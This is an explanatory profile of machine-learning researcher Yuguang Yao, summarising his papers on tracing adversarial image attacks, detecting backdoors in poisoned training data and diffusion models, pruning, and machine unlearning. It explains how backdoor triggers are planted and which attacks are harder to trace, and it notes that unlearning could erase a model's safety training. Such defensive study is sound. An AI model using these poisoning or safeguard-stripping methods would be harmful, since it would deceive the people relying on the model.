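# Yuguang Yao: career and research on adversarial attacks and machine unlearning

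## Education, research group and move to industry

Yuguang Yao is a machine-learning researcher who studies how attackers fool AI models and how developers can make a trained model forget. Since December 2024 he has been a Senior Research Scientist at Intuit AI Research, part of the company that makes the tax and accounting programs TurboTax and QuickBooks, and his homepage still listed that position in April 2026. He earned his PhD at Michigan State University in Sijia Liu's group, and most of his publications date from those years. His newest papers, from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), are about language models that use software tools.

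### The basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign after a change that a driver wouldn't notice. The change is called the perturbation, and the targeted model is called the victim model. In his dissertation, *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions*, Yao (2025) writes the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation. A typical limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. Within that limit, the attack algorithm searches for a δ that makes the victim model fail. Because the search depends on the victim model, δ may carry traces of it, which Yao's papers on tracing attacks try to exploit.

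A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned earlier from tampered training data, that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Suppose someone adds a few hundred scam messages to a spam filter's training data, labels them all as harmless, and puts the same odd phrase in each. The trained filter would catch ordinary spam as usual but let through anything containing the phrase.

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. A company that wants a photo-sorting model to run on a phone might prune 90% of the weights and accept a small loss of accuracy.

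Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it. If a customer asks a photo service to delete her pictures, erasing the files does not remove what a face-recognition model learned from them. The service could retrain the model from scratch without her pictures, which is called exact unlearning. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so most research goes into approximate unlearning, which uses less computation to try to match the retrained result.

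### Tsinghua and the shared bicycles

Yao first studied automation. His CV lists a bachelor's degree in the subject from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he studied from August 2014 to July 2018 with Hong Wang as his adviser. He was an exchange student at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland from August 2016 to February 2017. He then did two short research internships, one with Pan Hui at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in the summer of 2017 and one that winter with Yashu Liu at the AI lab of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company.

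Yao began doctoral study in August 2018 under Zhichao Cao and Yunhao Liu, working on wireless networks. His CV lists the period up to December 2020 under both Tsinghua and Michigan State. In his dissertation acknowledgements, he gives his time at Michigan State as six years, from 2019 to 2025, so he probably moved to the United States about a year into the doctorate.

The main product of this period was a radio system for shared bicycles. In *LoSee*, a two-page poster at a conference on embedded wireless systems in Beijing in February 2019, Yao, Ma and Xu proposed connecting the bicycles through LoRaWAN, a protocol for low-power, long-distance radio, instead of the mobile-phone network. In a longer paper with the same title in the same proceedings, Yao, Ma and Cao worked out how far such a system could reach. Each bicycle would send its GPS position to a gateway, which would forward it to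 a server. Distance weakens the signal, and bicycles that transmit on the same channel at the same time interfere with each other. The team measured the first effect by moving a single transmitter around, and modelled the second. They then looked for the radius at which the number of bicycles a gateway could serve equalled the number students would need.

Each gateway could reach about 1,031 metres and serve 423 bicycles, enough for two gateways to cover the Tsinghua campus. An active radio node drew about 60 milliwatts, compared with up to 400 for one on the older 2G phone network. The capacity figure was calculated and checked by simulation, but not tested on a working fleet. The demand estimate relies on guesses, such as that 5% of students with an early class cycle to it. Yao lists a Best Poster award for the work.

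### Michigan State and the OPTML group

In January 2021 Yao changed both adviser and field. His new adviser, Sijia Liu, joined Michigan State as an assistant professor that month, after three years at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and became an associate professor in July 2025. Yao's change of field may have been gradual, since in spring 2020 he was already teaching on a Michigan State course that combined artificial intelligence with networks of connected devices.

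Liu's group, Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML), sorts its main papers under two headings. "Trustworthy AI" covers robustness to attack, fairness and explaining a model's outputs. "Scalable AI" covers smaller models, training spread over many machines, and optimization methods that work without access to a model's internals. Yao has papers under both, including a 2022 paper on pruning in "Scalable AI" and a 2023 paper in "Trustworthy AI" that uses pruning to make unlearning easier.

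In early 2023, the OPTML Group thanked its funders, which included Michigan State, the MIT-IBM lab, Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation, the US military research agency DARPA, and DSO National Laboratories, a Singaporean defence research organisation. By April 2026, the list also included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Army Research Office, Amazon Research, and three organisations that fund or promote work on AI safety: Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Center for AI Safety. DSO has continued to fund work close to Yao's, giving Liu a grant in December 2025 to study backdoors in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems.

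DARPA, which matters most for Yao's own topic, asked researchers in its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme to work backwards from a digital attack to the tools behind it. Xiaoming Liu of Michigan State led a joint team with Northeastern University, with Xue Lin of Northeastern as co-leader. The team included Sijia Liu's group and entered the programme's second phase in May 2021, according to the OPTML Group's *News* page, a few months after Yao joined the group. Both Lius and Lin later worked with Yao, Guo and others on a 2024 monograph covering attacks meant to fool machines and fakes meant to fool people.

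Two fellow students in the group, Jinghan Jia and Yihua Zhang, appear repeatedly among Yao's co-authors. Jia shares first authorship of the 2023 paper on pruning and unlearning with Jiancheng Liu, and Yao is its fourth author. Anthropic chose Jia for its fellowship programme in AI safety research in November 2025, and the following spring Jia won first place in the Fitch H. Beach Award, the engineering college's highest honour for students. Zhang, who won the same award a year earlier and also held an IBM PhD fellowship, shares first authorship of the 2022 pruning paper with Yao. Liu's CV lists Zhang first and Yao's lists Yao first, but both mark the two as equal contributors.

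### Internships and dissertation

Yao interned at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab under Quanfu Fan from May to August 2021, and at Cisco Research from February 2023 to June 2024. His adviser at Cisco, Gaowen Liu, became a regular co-author. Their joint papers include the pruning-and-unlearning paper, a 2024 paper about backdoors in image generators, and *Safety Mirage*, a 2026 paper on the weaknesses of safety training. In October 2023 Yao gave an invited talk at Cisco on unlearning through pruning. He also helped lead the proposal that won a $75,000 Cisco research gift for a project on AI agents that keep learning in physical surroundings.

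He finished the doctorate in May 2025, five months after starting at Intuit. His dissertation, subtitled "Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning Models", starts from the DARPA programme and defines reverse engineering as "to reveal, to understand, to reconstruct". The first of its four studies aims to recover the original image from an adversarial example, and the second aims to infer facts about the victim model from the attack alone. The third examines poisoned training data in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and reports some unexpected benefits for defence as well as harm. The fourth applies unlearning to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

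That last study fits the title loosely, because the problem it describes comes mainly from an accident in the training data and not from deliberate deception. Certain harmless words happened to appear with refusals and others with answers. Yao accommodates the study by broadening his subject to cover any flaw in training data that causes trouble after release, whether or not anyone planted it. The dissertation does not cover all of his doctoral work, as the pruning papers have no chapter. In its introduction, Yao calls the chapters four works of his own, but in his CV he marks at least one co-author of each corresponding paper as an equal contributor.

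### Intuit and current interests

Yao's homepage now lists his interests as agents built on large language models (LLMs), adversarial machine learning, model pruning, prompt learning and optimization. LLM agents carry out tasks by calling other software, such as a search engine or a payroll system. Prompt learning improves a model's results by adjusting its input rather than its weights. Under optimization, he lists black-box and zeroth-order methods, which improve a system using only its outputs, and bi-level methods, in which one optimization problem sits inside another. He does not list unlearning, although some of his best-known papers are about it.

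Agents come first on that list, and his latest papers reflect this. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models, which score an agent's work at each step rather than at the end. Each test case gives the model the history of a task, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Some of the errors are isolated, and others come from complete runs in which mistakes accumulated. The team found clear differences between the reward models it tested, and those specialised for tool use showed promise.

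*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets the agents' mistakes directly. A language model reviews records of failed attempts and proposes short rules for avoiding similar failures. A selection step keeps the brief, general rules, and the system adds the relevant ones to the agent's prompt. This improved accuracy on both previously seen and new tools without changing the model's weights, and rules learned from one model also helped others. Ruocheng Guo, a Staff Research Scientist at Intuit AI Research, co-authored both papers.

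Yao lists ten patents, eight of them pending. Two of the pending ones continue his work on unlearning. One involves LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and is intended both to remove and to retain information. The other combines unlearning with quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Pending patents are applications, so these two are evidence of what he has worked on, not that an examiner has accepted the ideas as new.

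Yao was also a chair of AdvML Frontiers, a workshop series on adversarial machine learning, at the ICML conference in 2022 and 2023 and at NeurIPS in 2024. Sijia Liu founded the series, according to his Schmidt Sciences grantee profile.

Yao's CV listed 1,645 Google Scholar citations in March 2026. Liu, his adviser, had 15,819 a month later, about what one would expect given that his doctorate is nearly a decade older. Nearly all of Yao's papers have several authors, so the total doesn't measure his individual contribution. Counting his papers by surname can also be misleading, because a much-noticed 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on unlearning in language models has two authors named Y. Yao. In his CV, Liu marks the second, who is seventh in the list, as his student. The other, who is listed near the front as an equal contributor with Jia, is a different person.

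Yao's public record is technical. The closest it comes to a statement on AI risk is a passage at the end of the dissertation's chapter on vision-language models, where Yao warns that someone could use unlearning to erase a model's safety training and then publish the result for anyone to download. He calls for responsible deployment and oversight but does not say who should provide that oversight.

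## Tracing attacks on image models

Yao's work on tracing begins after a defender has found an adversarial example, whereas most research in the field is about creating such examples, detecting them or making models resist them. Suppose a website's image filter approves a banned picture, and the moderators discover that someone altered its pixels. They may want to know what the original picture looked like, how the alteration affected the filter, and which model the attacker used to design the alteration. Two papers from the DARPA programme, dated 2022 and 2023, address these questions. They use image classifiers that were already standard then, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

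How much a defender can learn from an attack depends on the attacker's method. An attacker with a copy of the victim model can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. An attacker without a copy has to submit many images and observe the model's outputs. A gradient depends closely on the model's internal design, so a perturbation built from one tends to carry more information about the model than a perturbation built from queries.

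### Recovering the perturbation

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), Gong, Yao and colleagues tried to recover both the original image and the perturbation from an attacked image. Gong and Yao contributed equally. The team used a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. It estimates the original from the attacked image x′, and subtracting that estimate from x′ gives an estimate of the perturbation. They first trained the denoiser in the usual way, to match the pixels of the original as closely as possible. The victim model gave the cleaned image the same label as the original in only 42.8% of cases.

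Ordinary denoising is inadequate because the attacker, unlike a source of random noise, chooses the perturbation to have a large effect on the model while barely changing the pixels. A denoiser can remove most of the perturbation but leave the harmful part, or smooth away details that the model needs.

Another simple method runs an attack in reverse to push the image back towards its true label. In a small test this restored the right label in up to 99.8% of cases, but it moved the image even further from the original. It also requires the defender to know the true label, and it doesn't recover the attack. When the team added the supposed perturbation to the original image, the victim model gave the attacked image's label at most 7.2% of the time.

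The team's own method, CDD-RED, keeps the denoiser but also trains it on labels. Write x̂ for the denoiser's estimate of the original x, and x̂′ = x + (x′ − x̂) for the original with the estimated perturbation added. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many pairs of original and attacked images:

‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ [CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x̂′), f(x′))]

The term ‖x̂ − x‖₁ adds up the pixel differences, as in ordinary denoising. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and f is an existing classifier. CE(f(x̂), f(x)) is small when the classifier treats the recovered image like the original. CE(f(x̂′), f(x′)) is small when the estimated perturbation misleads the classifier in the same way as the real one. λ, set at 0.025, controls how much the classifier's predictions count. The original image x is available during training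 because the team made the attacks itself. In use, the denoiser takes only x′ as input.

The team also cropped the training images and pasted patches of one into another, making the same change to the original and the attacked version. It excluded from the label terms any change that altered the classifier's decision. The label terms mattered far more than these extra images. With λ set to zero, the classifier gave the recovered image the original's label only 47.6% of the time.

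The team made 45,000 attacked photographs for training and validation, using three attack methods against five classifiers. It then compared three methods, including the plain denoiser and denoised smoothing, on 28,000 more. Denoised smoothing, an earlier defence by Hadi Salman and colleagues, is trained to restore the original label but not to reproduce the attack.

| Measure | Plain denoiser | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
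|---|---|---|---|
| Average pixel distance from the original (lower is better) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Recovered image gets the original's label | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked label | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

CDD-RED is better than denoised smoothing at recovering the attack, but denoised smoothing works just as well for getting the correct label.

That advantage varied on attacks that the denoiser hadn't seen in training. On one, which makes the model's internal features resemble those of another image, CDD-RED's estimated perturbation reproduced the attacked label in 63.5% of cases, against 35.8% for denoised smoothing. On another, which shifts brightness between neighbouring pixels, it did so in only 37.5%, hardly better than either baseline. CDD-RED was worst at restoring the original label when the attacker knew the denoiser and designed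 the perturbation to survive it. It then succeeded only 36.3% of the time, though it still beat the other two methods.

A related paper from the same year also puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, this time to protect a model whose owner won't reveal its weights. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, trained the denoiser using only the model's answers to queries, and added an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image, so that training needed fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this raised the share of images with a correct label and a guarantee against small perturbations from 19.2% to 54.9%, compared with a simpler query-based method. (The first author is Yimeng Zhang, not the Yihua Zhang of the pruning paper; Jinghan Jia is third.)

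### Identifying the victim model

An appendix to the CDD-RED paper includes an experiment that foreshadowed the next project. Gong and colleagues estimated the perturbation from an attack on AlexNet, a classifier they hadn't used in training, and compared it with a library of known attacks. The closest match was the same attack method used against VGG19, the model in the library most similar in design to AlexNet. This was a single example, but it suggested that perturbations carry recognisable traces of the victim model.

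Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* Yao, Jiancheng Liu and Gong contributed equally, and Yao's CV lists the paper under WACV 2025, a computer-vision conference. The idea came from work by Vishal Asnani, Xiaoming Liu and others, who inferred the design of image generators from the generators' output. Victim models should be harder to identify than generators, because a victim model only influences the attacker's search for a perturbation and doesn't produce it directly.

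The team built 135 victim models, one for every combination of four properties:

- architecture, the overall layout of the network (five types)
- kernel size, the width in pixels of the small filters that the network slides across an image (3, 5 or 7)
- activation function, the simple formula that the network applies to each intermediate result (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
- sparsity (0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the weights set to zero)

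The team attacked these models with seven methods and labelled each perturbation with the properties of its victim model. They then trained a small network, the parser, to predict the labels. The parser has shared early layers and four separate outputs, one for each property. It was trained on attacks made from 80% of the images and tested on attacks made from the rest. The basic test therefore used new images but the same victim models and attack methods as in training.

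If a perturbation comes from a model with kernel size 5, and the parser gives a probability of 20% to size 3, 70% to size 5 and 10% to size 7, it correctly predicts 5, and the training penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it had given size 5 only 10%, the penalty would have been about 2.3. Training adjusts the parser's weights to reduce these penalties. Each kernel size belongs to 45 of the 135 models, so guessing would be right for about 100 of 300 perturbations drawn evenly from them. On perturbations from projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, the parser was right 97.6% of the time, or for about 293 out of 300.

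That score depends on having the exact perturbation, which a defender can compute only with the original image in hand. Normally the defender has just the attacked image, so Yao and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the parser to estimate the perturbation. The score for kernel size then fell to 88.2%, or about 265 out of 300. These are the results for all four properties on CIFAR-10, with PGD allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels:

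| Property | Chance | With the exact perturbation | With an estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| Kernel size | 33% | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| Activation function | 33% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| Sparsity | 33% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| All four correct | 0.7% | 73.1% | 46.1% |

The parser performs far above chance throughout. Sparsity is the hardest property to infer, perhaps because a pruned network behaves much like the full one.

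The type of attack made a larger difference. In a test on a single architecture, the team averaged the scores for the other three properties, so chance was 33%. With estimated perturbations, the parser scored 94.2% on an attack that takes a single gradient step and about 60% on two attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. On Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that work, it scored 44%. The exact perturbation didn't improve the score on Square, so a better denoiser wouldn't either. An attacker who wanted to be hard to trace could use a method like Square.

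A parser trained on one attack method did reasonably well on similar unseen methods, such as other gradient attacks with the same kind of size limit, but poorly on different families. Training on a mixture of attacks improved the results for every attack except Square. Accuracy also dropped quickly when the victim model had an architecture that was not in the training data. Models trained to resist attacks were harder to identify because their gradients are weaker.

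The parser can only answer with one of the five architectures, even if the victim model is of a completely different kind. All the victim models were convolutional networks, mostly small ones, and the images were also small. High accuracy in this setting doesn't mean that a defender could identify an arbitrary model behind an attack found online.

The parser could be useful against transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs a perturbation against one model and uses it on another. It usually identified the model the perturbation was designed against. But Yao and colleagues also found that the more easily attacks transferred between two models, the harder it was to tell which of the two an attack was designed against, because the models' gradients were similar.

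The same finding suggests that a defender could use a model unlike the one the attacker used to create the attacks. In the team's test, transferred attacks reduced accuracy to zero when the two models matched. Changing only the activation function raised accuracy to 50.1%, and also changing kernel size and sparsity raised it to 66.3%, with almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary images. However, the defender would need to have the alternative model ready, and the attacker could start again with a new model.

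### Fakes meant to deceive people

The 2024 monograph by Yao, Guo and colleagues, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*, combines this research with work on fakes, such as a generated photograph of an event that never happened, from Xiaoming Liu's side of the collaboration. The 2023 tutorial *Reverse Engineering of Deception (RED)* at the computer-vision conference CVPR also covered both adversarial attacks and fakes, and described the task as finding and cataloguing the "fingerprints" that attacks leave. Yao lists a talk there in June 2023.

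Adding fakes changes what can be traced. A newsroom that receives a suspicious photograph has no victim model to look for, because the target is the reader, but it can try to identify the kind of generator that made the picture. This should be easier in one respect, since the generator produces every pixel and can leave a mark of its design on the whole image. Asnani, whose work on generators inspired the victim-model paper, is a co-author of the monograph. DARPA's *RED* page lists falsified media alongside attacks on machine learning, so the wider scope matches what the funder wanted.

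### Finding backdoors

A backdoor attack leaves evidence in the training data, so a company that trains a model on outside images may want to find the few that someone has tampered with. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for such images without a trusted clean dataset or a hand-chosen cut-off score. They started from an existing test that multiplies an image's pixel values by numbers from 2 to 12. The model usually changes its answer as an image gets brighter, but a strong backdoor trigger can keep the answer the same.

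The existing test can miss tampered images because brightening washes out the trigger, and it can flag clean images because dark objects in them survive the brightening. The team's method therefore learns a mask that picks out the part of the image where the trigger acts, and alternates between improving the mask and updating its list of suspect images. It treats any image with a score above zero as tampered.

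The team measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a tampered image scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the new method averaged 0.89, against 0.66 for the original test and 0.85 for STRIP, the best alternative. STRIP did better on six of the eight attacks, but it needs clean data and scored only 0.14 on an attack designed to evade a common group of detectors. The new method did poorly on an attack called DFST, scoring 0.58.

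Removing most of the tampered images doesn't always remove the backdoor. In one test on a 200-class dataset, Pal and colleagues caught 93.5% of the tampered images, removed everything they had flagged and retrained the model. The backdoor still worked 89.3% of the time, down from 99.6%, even though tampered images had fallen from 10% of the data to well under 1%. In other tests, retraining almost eliminated the backdoor. Instead of deleting the images and retraining, a defender could also try to make the model unlearn them.

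In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), Pan, Yao and colleagues studied diffusion models trained on tampered images. Yao mentored Pan, and the two contributed equally. When the team asked for the affected class, the trigger appeared in a larger share of the generated images than of the training images with that label. This is bad for users of the generator but can help defenders, because the trigger becomes easier to find. When the team ran three existing detectors on generated images instead of the training data, AUROC rose in all 54 comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.252.

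Generated images can also serve as cleaner training data. When only a few training images are tampered with, most generated images that contain the trigger still match their labels, so a classifier is less likely to learn to link the trigger to the wrong answer. In one test where 1% of the data was tampered with, training a classifier on generated images cut the backdoor's success rate from 87.1% to 0.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. When 5% was tampered with, the backdoor still worked 55.6% of the time. A defender usually doesn't know that percentage in advance, so relying on this method alone would be risky.

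## Pruning a network to help it forget data

In 2023, a team that included Yao reported that approximate unlearning works better when most of a network's weights are zero. A year earlier, Yao had worked on how to choose which weights to set to zero.

### Choosing which weights to keep

Pruning is difficult because the weights depend on one another. Once some are removed, the rest need retraining, and after that it might have been better to remove different ones. The standard solution, iterative magnitude pruning, removes a small share of the weights closest to zero, resets the others to earlier values, retrains the network and repeats. This often produces a "winning ticket", a pruned network at least as accurate as the original, but it takes many rounds of training. One-shot magnitude pruning removes all the unwanted weights at once and retrains once, which is much faster but usually lowers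 accuracy.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, tried to combine the accuracy of the first method with the speed of the second. They described pruning as two problems, one inside the other:

- Outer problem: choose the mask m that minimises ℓ(m ⊙ θ*(m)).
- Inner problem: for a given m, find θ*(m), the weights θ that minimise ℓ(m ⊙ θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖₂².

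Here θ is the list of weights, and the mask m is a list of ones and zeros with a fixed limit on the number of ones. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask removes the corresponding weight. The training loss ℓ measures the network's errors, and the γ term keeps the weights small and the calculation stable.

If a network had three weights and could keep only two, an engineer could train it under each of the three possible masks and choose the best one. With millions of weights, there are too many masks to try, so the method estimates how the best weights would change if the mask changed slightly. That normally requires inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives. The team assumed that the second derivatives with respect to the weights are zero, a common simplification. Because the mask and the weights are multiplied together, the calculation then needs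 only the gradients that training already uses.

The resulting algorithm, BiP, starts from a trained network and alternates between adjusting the weights on one batch of images and using another batch to adjust a score for each weight. It keeps the weights with the highest scores.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, BiP removed 89% of the weights in 86 minutes without reducing accuracy. Iterative pruning took 620 minutes to remove 87%, and one-shot pruning removed only 49% before accuracy fell. BiP removed at least as many weights as iterative pruning in five of six such comparisons. The exception was a smaller network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where BiP removed 67% and iterative pruning 74%. These times cover only finding the pruned network, and the team left measuring how much faster such networks run on real hardware to future work.

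### What counts as forgetting

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) used pruning to help a network forget data. The paper was a spotlight at that year's NeurIPS conference, and Cisco helped fund the research.

The team compared approximate methods with exact unlearning in two settings. In one, the forget set was an entire class, such as every picture of a ship. In the other, it was a random 10% of the training images. They used five measures:

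- Unlearning accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model now gets wrong.
- Membership-inference efficacy is the share of the forget set that an attacker's classifier labels as never used in training.
- Remaining accuracy is the share of the retain set that the model gets right.
- Test accuracy is the share of new images that it gets right, leaving out any forgotten class.
- Run time is the time that unlearning takes.

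For the first four, the aim is to match a model retrained without the forget set, so a higher score isn't always better. If a company deletes a random tenth of its animal photos and retrains, the new model will still recognise most of the deleted cats, because it has learned from thousands of others. In the team's random test, the retrained model got 5.41% of the forget set wrong, so that was the target. A model that got half of those images wrong would be damaged, and its strange errors might reveal which images the company had deleted. When the forget set is a whole class, the retrained model has no examples of that class to learn from, so the target is a 100% error rate.

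The membership measure is a limited test of forgetting. In the random test, the retrained model had seen none of the forget set, but the attacker's classifier labelled only 13.12% of it as unseen. An approximate method can therefore match the retrained model's score even if a better attacker could still tell that the deleted images were used in training.

### Why fewer weights might help

Jia and colleagues' mathematical argument concerns gradient ascent, an unlearning method that adjusts the weights to increase the error on the images in the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to reduce it. This doesn't fully undo an image's influence, because the image also changed the weights from which every later training step began, making those steps slightly different.

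The team estimated the error that remains:

e(m) = O(η² t ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖₂ σ(m))

- e(m) is the distance between the weights after gradient ascent and the weights after retraining, for a network with mask m.
- O means that the expression gives an upper limit, up to a constant factor.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and t is the number of steps.
- θ_0 is the list of weights before training, and θ_t is the list after t steps.
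- m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0) is the change in each weight, with zeros for the pruned ones, and ‖·‖₂ is the length of that list: the square root of the sum of its squares.
- σ(m) is the largest singular value of the loss's second-derivative matrix among the weights that remain. It measures how sharply the gradient can change as those weights move.

As a made-up example, suppose training changes three weights by 3, 4 and 12. The length of the change is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Pruning the third weight reduces it to √(9 + 16) = 5. If η, t and σ stay the same, the limit on the error falls by about 62%.

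The toy case favors pruning because it removes the weight that changed most. One-shot pruning removes the weights closest to zero, which may have changed little, and the remaining weights may change more when the network depends on them alone. The proof also drops terms that are small when the learning rate is small. Most importantly, it covers only gradient ascent and the removal of a single data point, whereas the experiments remove thousands of images and use several other methods. The bound gives a reason to expect pruning to help, but the main evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

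### Two ways to use sparsity

The team's first method, "prune first, then unlearn", has three steps:

1. Set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, for example 95% of them.
2. Train the remaining weights to recover the network's accuracy.
3. Apply an existing unlearning method to the pruned network.

The simplest choice for the third step is fine-tuning, or training the network for a few more rounds on the retain set alone. As the network adapts to those images, it gradually loses what it learned only from the images to be forgotten.

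A pruning method that relies heavily on the forget set can build that data's influence into the pattern of zeros. Iterative pruning repeatedly trains on the full data. Of the three pruning methods compared, it gave the best test accuracy, but forgetting got worse as sparsity rose. One-shot pruning worked best overall. BiP, which was not among the three, also uses training data to choose its mask, so it might share the drawback of iterative pruning.

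The second method, sparsity-aware unlearning, combines pruning and forgetting in one process. It starts from the full network and fine-tunes it on the retain set while minimising

L(θ) + γ‖θ‖₁

L(θ) is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The added term pushes every weight towards zero, and a larger γ makes the push stronger. The training loss counteracts this push for weights that are important for the retain set, but not for weights that mattered mainly for the forget set.

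Starting with a large γ and reducing it steadily worked best, because this first shrinks the network's weights and then restores its accuracy. In the random test, it gave a test accuracy of 91.26%, compared with 87.30% for a constant γ. Most later papers call the method ℓ1-sparse.

### Results

These are the main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Each approximate method's results should be close to those of retraining on the same kind of network, full or pruned. For sparsity-aware unlearning, the comparison is with retraining on the full network.

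| Method | One class: unlearning accuracy | One class: test accuracy | Random 10%: unlearning accuracy | Random 10%: membership efficacy | Random 10%: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, full network | 100.00 | 94.83 | 5.41 | 13.12 | 94.42 |
| Fine-tuning, full network | 22.53 | 94.31 | 6.83 | 14.97 | 90.13 |
| Sparsity-aware unlearning | 100.00 | 93.40 | 5.35 | 12.71 | 91.26 |
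| Retraining, 95% pruned | 100.00 | 91.80 | 6.77 | 14.17 | 93.33 |
| Fine-tuning, 95% pruned | 73.64 | 94.32 | 5.97 | 13.36 | 90.29 |

The abstract's "77%" gain is in percentage points and comes from the first column, where fine-tuning the full network made it misclassify 22.53% of the forgotten class and sparsity-aware unlearning raised this to 100%. The gain is specific to forgetting a class. When the task was to forget random images, plain fine-tuning was already within 1.42 points of the target, and the main weakness of sparsity-aware unlearning was a test accuracy about three points below that of retraining.

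Pruning first reduced the average gap from retraining for all four methods that the team tried, both when forgetting a class and when forgetting random images. For fine-tuning, the gap fell from 25.78 to 11.50 points when forgetting a class, but only from 2.74 to 1.92 with random images. With gradient ascent, the pruned network forgot more of the class, but its accuracy on the retain set was 87.74%, compared with 92.60% without pruning.

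Jia and colleagues report that their approach takes about 7% as long as retraining. In their detailed results for forgetting a class, the figure is closer to 6% (2.53 minutes against 43.23). The times for "prune first, then unlearn" appear to exclude the pruning and the training that follows it, so the method makes most sense for a company that has already pruned its model for other reasons.

At 99% sparsity, the network forgot better but lost some accuracy on the retain set and on new images. The team used 95% sparsity for most tests but only 83% for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, to protect test accuracy.

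Results were less consistent on other datasets and networks. When the team removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the retrained model got 24.76% of the forget set wrong, while the plainly fine-tuned model got only 0.78% wrong. Sparsity-aware unlearning came much closer, at 20.77%, but its membership score was still 13 points short of the target. With another network, VGG-16, pruning barely helped fine-tuning to forget random images, reducing the gap in unlearning accuracy from 6.27 to 6.01 points.

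### Backdoors and transfer learning

Unlearning can also remove a backdoor if the defender knows which training images someone tampered with, perhaps from a detector like the one in Pal and Yao's 2024 paper. Jia and colleagues trained a model on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger, and the backdoor worked every time. Fine-tuning on the clean images weakened the backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and weakened it more at 90% sparsity. Sparsity-aware unlearning also removed the backdoor effectively, without pruning the network first.

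The other use is in transfer learning, where a developer trains a model on one large dataset and adapts it to a smaller task. Some classes in the large dataset can hurt performance on the later task. Saachi Jain and others had earlier removed such classes by retraining. Jia and colleagues had the model unlearn them, which took about half as long as retraining. After unlearning 300 ImageNet classes, the model reached 47.37% accuracy on a scene-recognition task, compared with 47.31% for retraining and 46.55% with no classes removed. The benefit is mostly the time saved, since accuracy rose by less than one point with either method.

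### Stronger tests of forgetting

After a customer's photographs are deleted, an attacker should not be able to tell that the model once learned from them. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers had been testing this with weak attacks. The team tested sparsity-aware unlearning and several other methods.

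A weak attack applies one rule to every image, such as "if the model is more than 90% confident, it was trained on this picture". But a model may be 95% confident about an ordinary photo of a ship that it was never trained on. The same confidence about a blurred ship photographed from above would suggest that the model was trained on that photo. Hayes and colleagues' stronger attack, U-LiRA, makes a separate rule for each image. The attacker trains many similar models, some that learn the image and then unlearn it and others that are never trained on it, and checks which group the real model's confidence fits better.

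The team trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method 40 times on each model, removing 200 images from a single class each time. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sparsity-aware unlearning and SCRUB were the only methods that brought the weak attack's accuracy below 55%. But U-LiRA was generally more accurate than the weak attack, and Hayes and colleagues concluded that the usual tests overstate the privacy that approximate unlearning provides.

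They also found that unlearning with either SCRUB or the sparsity method made more than half of the images in the retain set, which nobody had asked to delete, easier to identify as training data. Jia and colleagues had found that pruning made the retain set harder to identify, but they used a weak attack and reported an average, which can hide harm to individual images.

U-LiRA assumes a powerful attacker who knows how the company trained the model and has similar data. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that a privacy test should consider the worst case. That seems right when a company promises deletion, since it can't choose who attacks the model later.

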